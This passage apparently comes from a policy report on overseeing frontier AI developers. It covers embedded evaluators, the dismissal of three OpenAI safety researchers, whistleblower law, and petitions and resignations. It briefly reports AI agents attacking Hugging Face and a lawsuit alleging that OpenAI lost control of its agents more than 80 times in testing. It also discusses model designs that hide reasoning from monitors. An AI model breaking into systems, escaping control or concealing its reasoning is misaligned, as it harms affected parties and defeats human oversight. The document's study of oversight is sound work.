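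Finally, somebody besides the company and the evaluator should receive the full report. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's and can put pressure on executives, but it is less able to reassure the public because it belongs to the organisation under review. A government testing institute or a small panel of scientists with no stake in any developer could read the report under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions fit the agreed list. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Agreeing on a reader in advance would be quicker, and the company would know from the start that an outsider would check its redactions.

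None of this helps if the company can end the review before there is anything to publish. The contract should let the evaluator announce that a review has begun and, if the company stops it, say when it did so and what reason it gave.

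## Protecting employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records matter and what the records leave out. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, which gave staff reason to wonder whether helping evaluators could put their jobs at risk. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

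### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why developers should keep models' chains of thought readable. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. The fullest account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*:

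1. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.
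2. During the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.
3. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak.
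4. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.
5. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking.

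Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the access for recruiting and says she asked the company to remove it, but the company did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

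OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the firings were not about raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

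OpenAI has not publicly said what information it thinks the three mishandled or who received it. The three can't fully prove their innocence either, because some of the messages no longer exist. The timing fits a real search for a leak, which would naturally start with employees who talked to outsiders, but it also fits a company using a leak investigation as an excuse to get rid of critics.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself. But he gave it little credit for agreeing with the letter's recommendations, since it would have said so either way. He thought staff would be convinced only by actions that required OpenAI to give something up. One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, has not come true. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, though with less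 access than METR had proposed.

The dispute has since reached Congress. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to respond by 13 November. They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

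### How silence spreads

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they have seen others punished for speaking. This can happen at OpenAI even if the company's account of the dismissals is correct, because other employees don't know which action led to them.

Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her. She is 90 per cent sure that OpenAI is telling the truth, but she thinks that if it isn't, talking frankly with METR would give her a 50 per cent chance of losing her job. Her overall risk is 5 per cent, which is an expected loss of $50,000, and the benefit of talking goes mostly to other people. She could reasonably stay silent while believing that OpenAI probably did nothing wrong.

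When an employee stays silent, problems are less likely to be exposed, so the company has less reason to fix them. An evaluator might not notice that she is holding back, because interviews would still take place and people would still answer politely.

There is some evidence that this happened. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Counting reports to OpenAI's hotline before and after October wouldn't show whether staff had become afraid, since a fall could mean that people were frightened or had less to report.

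OpenAI could limit the damage without discussing anyone's personnel file by publishing the rule it was enforcing. If the rule was "never send training code outside the company", an engineer could talk to METR and leave out training code. An engineer who knows only that three people broke OpenAI's trust is safest avoiding METR.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. In both cases the public had to choose between two accounts of the same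 events, as it did with OpenAI in 2026.

OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside knew what the information was. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models better from spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department officially warned him for doing so. He also says the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Balesni describes doing much the same two years later.

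The following month, journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reports. The harm from such agreements extends beyond the few people who sign them, because an employee who expects to leave one day may avoid collecting the evidence she would need to criticise the company.

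In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Only seven gave their names, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to:

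- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish employees who go public with risk-related confidential information after other routes have failed.

OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline meets only part of the second request because complaints still go to the company. Embedded evaluators could now serve as the independent organisation the signatories wanted, if employees can safely approach them.

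### Five routes for an employee with a concern

The table lists the routes for raising a concern, starting with the one that keeps it closest to the company. An employee does not have to try them in this order, and under some laws she can lose protection by waiting to contact a regulator.

| Route | Main protection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Company policy; for some staff, California law | Managers work out who complained |
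| Board | Company policy, and perhaps California law | Directors send the concern back to the executives it is about |
| Authorised contact with an evaluator | The evaluation agreement, if employees can rely on it | The company later says that the employee went beyond the authorisation |
| Regulator | Whistleblower law, if the concern fits its terms | The regulator is slow or lacks the power to act |
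| Press | Very little in the US; some in the EU | Dismissal or a lawsuit, and suspicion of innocent colleagues |

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and allows employees to use a 24-hour anonymous line instead of going to a manager. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations. Employees may find that arrangement less reassuring since learning in October that security staff had asked their colleagues to unlock their phones.

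The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company employees, criticised the first version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. OpenAI now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. It promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, it checks on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

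AIWI also found serious gaps. Employees have no stated right to appeal or to take a rejected concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not say how independent the Compliance team is from executives, and it publishes nothing about how many reports it receives or what happens to them. The promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce in court, because most American technology employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid.

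AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but it reviewed only the document and could not tell how OpenAI treats people who use it. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none by January 2026. Those three companies may have good internal policies, but job applicants and outside evaluators can't check.

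AIWI warns that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal whistleblowers could make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were safer, because most people complain internally first. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 go outside, and that 90 of the internal group and 10 of the external group suffer retaliation. About 9 per cent of the internal group would have suffered retaliation, compared with 20 per cent of the external group. Either way, AIWI is right to advise employees with a serious concern to see their own lawyer before reporting it, because the company's lawyers have to act for the company.

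Directors can overrule executives, so employees with concerns about executives have good reason to tell the board. But contact with the board did not keep the 2026 researchers in their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Aschenbrenner says telling the board got him a warning. A developer could fix this by giving safety staff a written right to contact a named outside director without telling their managers.

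**Authorised contact with an evaluator.** An employee can usually explain a technical problem to METR or Apollo Research much faster than to a government lawyer, and an evaluator inside the company can check the records. But employees still need the company's permission to talk, under both Anthropic's fairly open rules and OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff. Korbak's case suggests that this permission may offer little protection if the employee and the company later disagree about which app he used or what he said.

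An employee who is unsure whether her concern is serious can get advice before using any of these routes. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The service can't investigate the company, but it may keep an employee from risking her career over a misunderstanding.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another protected employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include external evaluators, journalists or campaigners. It is unclear whether a court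 would count an outside director as someone with authority over an employee.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI had not explicitly promised either the updates or the quarterly reports in its policy. If a protected employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help employees in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where they can't see the company's evidence.

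Federal protection has more gaps. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law, but the Supreme Court ruled in the Digital Realty case that its ban on retaliation covers only those who have reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The ban does not protect an employee who is fired after telling only her manager that the company is misleading investors.

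Regulators need these reports because they may not know which records to demand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee could tell the state's lawyers which internal reports describe those incidents.

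The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in some respects. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but staff can go straight to the authorities. If the company then dismisses them, it must show that their report was not the reason. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It mainly helps people who work in Europe, and they must have reasonable grounds to think that a breach has occurred or is likely.

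A journalist can create pressure within hours, but American law gives very little protection to an employee who leaks confidential information to the press. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. A leak can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. If the three OpenAI employees are telling the truth, they lost their jobs because of an investigation that began after someone else talked to The Information.

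### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower laws developed mainly to protect people who report crimes, fraud and regulatory violations. AI developers can take large risks without breaking a law or regulation. The Right to Warn signatories made this point in 2024, when few rules applied to advanced AI.

SB 53 closes part of the gap by protecting an employee who reasonably believes that her company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many of the problems safety staff worry about are smaller, slower or less certain.

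The table applies these rules to some examples. The answers are this reference's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

| An employee in California reports that | Has the company broken a law? | Is she protected? |
|---|---|---|
| The company publicly claims to monitor all its agents but monitors a tenth of them | Probably, if the claim misleads people about catastrophic risk | Probably |
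| A model can help amateurs make a deadly virus, and its safeguards do not work | Perhaps not | Probably, if risk is part of her job |
| Agents have broken into a customer's systems and caused $1 million of damage | Possibly | Probably, under an older state law that covers reports of suspected lawbreaking |
| A new design will make models' reasoning harder to read | No | Doubtful, because the danger is hard to call specific |
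| Managers gave an evaluator four days for a test that needed 20 | No | Probably not |

Balesni's warnings about opaque models most resemble the fourth example. Losing the ability to read a model's reasoning might contribute to a catastrophe years later, but an employee would struggle to name the incident it would cause. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not passed when AIWI wrote in January 2026, would extend protection beyond California. It would cover a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", so it might not help much with this kind of worry.

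Outsiders can widen the protection without a new law by persuading developers to add commitments to their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that the company has broken its framework is reporting a legal violation. If campaigners persuaded OpenAI to promise in its framework to keep models' reasoning readable, a researcher who warned that a new design broke that promise would have a much stronger claim to protection. The promise must be precise, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a commitment to "take monitoring seriously".

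### Terms for an evaluation agreement

Developers and evaluators can cover some of what the law leaves out. Four terms would have made the OpenAI dispute less likely or easier to resolve.

**Written rules on what staff may share.** The developer should list what employees may tell evaluators freely, what needs approval, and what they must never disclose. The rules should also say which messaging apps employees may use and whether disappearing messages are allowed. Requests for approval should have a deadline, perhaps two working days, and go to someone other than the employee's manager. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the three asked it for rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If each employee had signed a dated copy of the rules, that copy would show who was right.

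New restrictions should apply only to later conversations. The developer should also agree not to fire anyone for a first good-faith mistake. OpenAI has said it will remain "extremely forgiving" of such mistakes, so it would lose little by putting this in writing.

The evaluator should choose which employees to interview, and no manager should attend or see the notes. It should also interview many employees who have not asked to talk. If it interviews 40 randomly chosen employees and five who approached it themselves, a manager who obtains the list of 45 names has a one in nine chance of guessing a volunteer. At half an hour each, the 40 extra interviews take 20 hours, which a team embedded for several months has time for. The extra interviews do little to protect someone who reveals a fact that only one other person knew.

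Anyone leaving the safety team should be able to have a final interview, and no exit agreement should forbid it. Someone who has resigned has less to lose, although she may still own shares or need a reference.

When an employee's job includes working with an evaluator, both sides should keep a short log of each conversation, with the date, the topic, any documents shared and the person who approved it. Korbak could have used such a log to show that OpenAI had authorised his contacts, and OpenAI could have identified any conversation missing from it. But a company could use a log of confidential interviews to work out whom to suspect, so the evaluator should keep that log and show it only to an independent reviewer, with the employee's consent.

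**Independent review before dismissal.** This should apply to anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator during the past year. It could take ten working days:

1. The company suspends the employee's access to sensitive systems if it needs to, but keeps paying her.
2. It tells her in writing which rule it thinks she broke, when, and on what evidence.
3. She replies, with her own lawyer if she wants one.
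4. A reviewer from outside the company, such as a retired judge, examines the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The company and the evaluator choose the reviewer together before any dispute arises.
5. The reviewer tells the board whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether the company treated other people in the same way.
6. If executives dismiss her against the reviewer's advice, the evaluator may publish that fact, provided that she agrees.

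The comparison in step 5 may matter most. If 30 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only its most outspoken critics among them, the rule would look like a pretext, whereas dismissing all 30 would make the company's account much more believable. Only someone with access to the company's records can find out how OpenAI applied the rule, and neither the public nor the three researchers have that access.

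Companies will object that leaks are urgent and that a guilty employee could raise a safety concern just to delay her dismissal. Suspending her access would remove most of the urgency, and the delay would cost the company two weeks' pay. A reviewer could also protect an honest company. OpenAI says it has evidence it can't discuss. A retired judge could read that evidence and, without revealing it, say that it justified the dismissals.

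Smaller punishments are harder to notice than a dismissal. The company could move an employee to a dull project, cut her bonus or stop inviting her to meetings, so the reviewer should compare her pay and duties with those of similar colleagues six and 12 months after she raises a concern. OpenAI does its own check 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, which would probably be before her next bonus.

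Employees do not sign the agreement between a developer and an evaluator, so it does not automatically give them any rights. The agreement should state that employees can enforce the terms that protect them, and the developer should repeat those terms in its employment contracts. Otherwise, only the evaluator can complain about a breach, and it may not want to risk its access to protect one person's job.

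## Petitions, resignations and campaigns as outside pressure

A watchdog has no contract with an AI developer, so the company can't end its access or remove passages from its reports. But a watchdog usually knows much less than an embedded evaluator. In the earlier model, watchdogs mainly raise L, the company's loss when a problem becomes public, and they rely on insiders for much of what they know.

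| Case | What insiders did | What outsiders did | What the company did | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's drone contract, 2018 | Signed a petition; some resigned | Publicised the dispute and supported the staff | Let the contract end and renounced AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Petitioned against one member | Supported the petition; another member resigned | Dissolved the council | Yes, but the protest won no stronger body |
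| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | Former staff described the company's old promises | Appealed to two state attorneys general | Kept the nonprofit in control but ended limits on profit | It rests on agreements with the states, not only on a promise |
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | One employee objected in public | Published what OpenAI had demanded | Defended the subpoenas | No clear gain |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,200 signed | Helped organise the letter | Endorsed it | President Trump rejected a slowdown |
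| Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Coxon resigned; current staff backed him | Spread his warning | Called for slower progress within days | Too early to tell |

### Google's work for the Pentagon

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. That April about 4,000 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's involvement (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). In their letter, they warned of damage to Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

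About a dozen Google employees resigned. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. More than 1,000 AI researchers then signed a letter supporting the protesters, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Google wanted to hire people like these researchers, so their support made the warning about recruitment more believable.

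On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Google soon published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

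In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when the news leaked, and the number of signatories later reached about 1,000. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

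Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

Giving way would also have hurt Google more. Anthropic had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering contractors to stop using its products. Other large companies had accepted the terms, so Google did not stand out by accepting them too.

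After OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have been the decisive pressure, but OpenAI also drew extra attention by signing soon after Anthropic refused.

### An ethics council that lasted nine days

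On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI ethics, which would meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Academics and campaigners supported the petition, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

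The protesters had asked Google to remove one member of the council, but Google dissolved the whole council. This may have been a small loss, since the council could only advise. But the protest gave Google no particular reason to create a body with more power.

Critics of OpenAI's embedded assessments face a similar risk. If bad publicity led OpenAI to cancel the pilot, Apollo Research would lose its access to training records and nobody else would necessarily gain it. Campaigners who object to weak oversight should name the terms that would satisfy them, such as letting the evaluator choose which employees to interview, so that the company can answer the criticism by improving the arrangement.

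### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a business that the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control.

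Opponents could appeal to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both supervise charities and could challenge the plan. A coalition of Californian nonprofits asked their attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In April 2025 former employees joined Nobel laureates, law professors and nonprofits in an open letter asking both officials to stop the plan.

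Twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. They said that OpenAI's leaders had presented the nonprofit's control as essential to its mission and had used it to recruit people. An outside lawyer who had read OpenAI's charter could not have given evidence about what its leaders had told staff.

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. This is unusually good evidence that the campaign had an effect, because the company itself connected the decision to outside pressure. It is unclear how much the former employees contributed, since the officials might have objected without them.

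The final agreement in October 2025 gave the critics some of what they wanted:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI had already given it a similar power, but now the states had a commitment that it would keep it.

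OpenAI still removed the cap on investors' profits. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's, so the Foundation's control depends on directors being willing to overrule a company they also run. But these terms should be harder to abandon than Google's weapons pledge, because the attorneys general are parties to them and can object. California showed it was willing to confront OpenAI by suing the company in November 2026.

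### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small AI policy group. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. The subpoena covered private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety law, as well as documents about OpenAI and Musk.

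OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by supporting Musk's position. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them. Encode said he was not. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, but that does little to explain why it wanted a critic's messages about a state law.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, which he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". He warned that OpenAI could become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His remark helped Calvin because it was harder to dismiss as an attack by someone working for Musk.

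Achiam still worked at OpenAI in July 2026, so he did not lose his job over the remark. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one case, and OpenAI's dismissals that October probably had a stronger effect on what its employees expect.

A subpoena can frighten a small watchdog group even if the group never hands over a document, because it has to pay lawyers and may stop hearing from employees. Watchdogs should collect employees' names only when they need them. They should also delete contact details on a regular schedule before any dispute starts, because deleting evidence may be illegal once a group expects a lawsuit.

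### *Pacing the Frontier*

Less than a year after the subpoenas, Encode helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* (late July 2026), a letter that OpenAI endorsed. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

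One copy of the letter lists 1,171 employees of AI companies, and more signed later. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

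The employee totals are rough, and many of these people do not do research. The shares therefore don't show what most AI researchers think.

Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Outsiders are well placed to do this because employees of rival companies may be wary of organising together. The signatures also let an engineer at Google who had worried privately see that nearly 200 colleagues were willing to voice the same concern in public.

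*Pacing the Frontier* put little pressure on the companies, because the letter's demand was addressed to the government and the companies' own leaders supported it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In contrast, Google's staff in 2018 had asked for something their management did not want to do. Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were agreeing with their company's position, which probably explains why so many felt able to use their names.

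Its signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately setting the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Achiam signed but hoped the new tools would not become excessive. The government therefore could not assume all the signatories would support a particular limit.

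### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had specialised in pretraining (the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data) rather than safety. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

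Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This made his sincerity easier to believe, because he had given up money and no longer had a financial reason to exaggerate what Anthropic's technology could do.

Current employees supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Fortune, 2026). Readers who suspected Coxon of misrepresenting his colleagues could now read one colleague's views directly.

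Coxon says he decided on his own to leave the industry and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits quickly spread his statements, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Some supporters of faster AI development suspected a coordinated plot to get regulations that would favour the largest companies. Accepting help with publicity does not make his warning insincere, but nonprofits that helped him can reduce suspicion by disclosing how they helped and who funds them.

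Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he was saying in public what researchers discuss in private, not revealing company secrets. Revealing no secrets probably lowered his legal risk, but it also meant that journalists and evaluators learned about the fears inside Anthropic without getting a document or failed test to investigate. Anthropic also lost an employee who was worried enough to object.

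About two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had more quietly left Anthropic's safety team for METR. A resignation like his can give an evaluator knowledge that stays useful for years. But he would need a cooling-off period before leading METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### Did this pressure lead to the September pledges?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The timing and Amodei's comment suggest that Coxon's resignation forced the companies to act, but they don't prove it.

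Events before September make this less convincing. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, Altman talked about the need to set the pace. He said in September that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR had been studying Anthropic's rate of progress from inside the company since 12 August.

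In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Executives have reasons to prefer this explanation to admitting that they gave in to pressure, but it fits what both companies were saying before Coxon left.

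*Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for embedded evaluators, so it is hard to credit the letter with that promise. But the letter may have made it safer for Amodei to call more broadly for slower progress, because he knew that many researchers at rival companies would support the call. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Coxon had helped prepare the public to receive Amodei's essay well. He also notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale.

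Coxon's resignation most plausibly affected when Amodei published his essay and how much attention he got. Dated drafts would help settle whether the resignation also led to the promise of embedded evaluators. It did not if the promise was already in a draft from August, but it may have if Amodei added the promise on 10 September.

A simpler explanation for Altman's promise is that OpenAI would have looked bad if it refused outsiders access once Anthropic had promised it. Amodei has described using this kind of competition deliberately. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz doubts that all these recruits are sincere,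 since praising Anthropic's values may help them get the job.

Safety researchers looking for work can use the same method. A candidate who turns down a company because it won't let staff speak to evaluators should tell the recruiter why, because otherwise the company may assume she wanted more money.

### Scorecards

An employee who resigns gives up her job and can apply this pressure only once. Publishing a scorecard requires less sacrifice, because anyone who can read the companies' published documents can make one, and a new edition can come out every year. Well-known examples include AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute.

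The nonprofit SaferAI produced one of the most detailed assessments of AI companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

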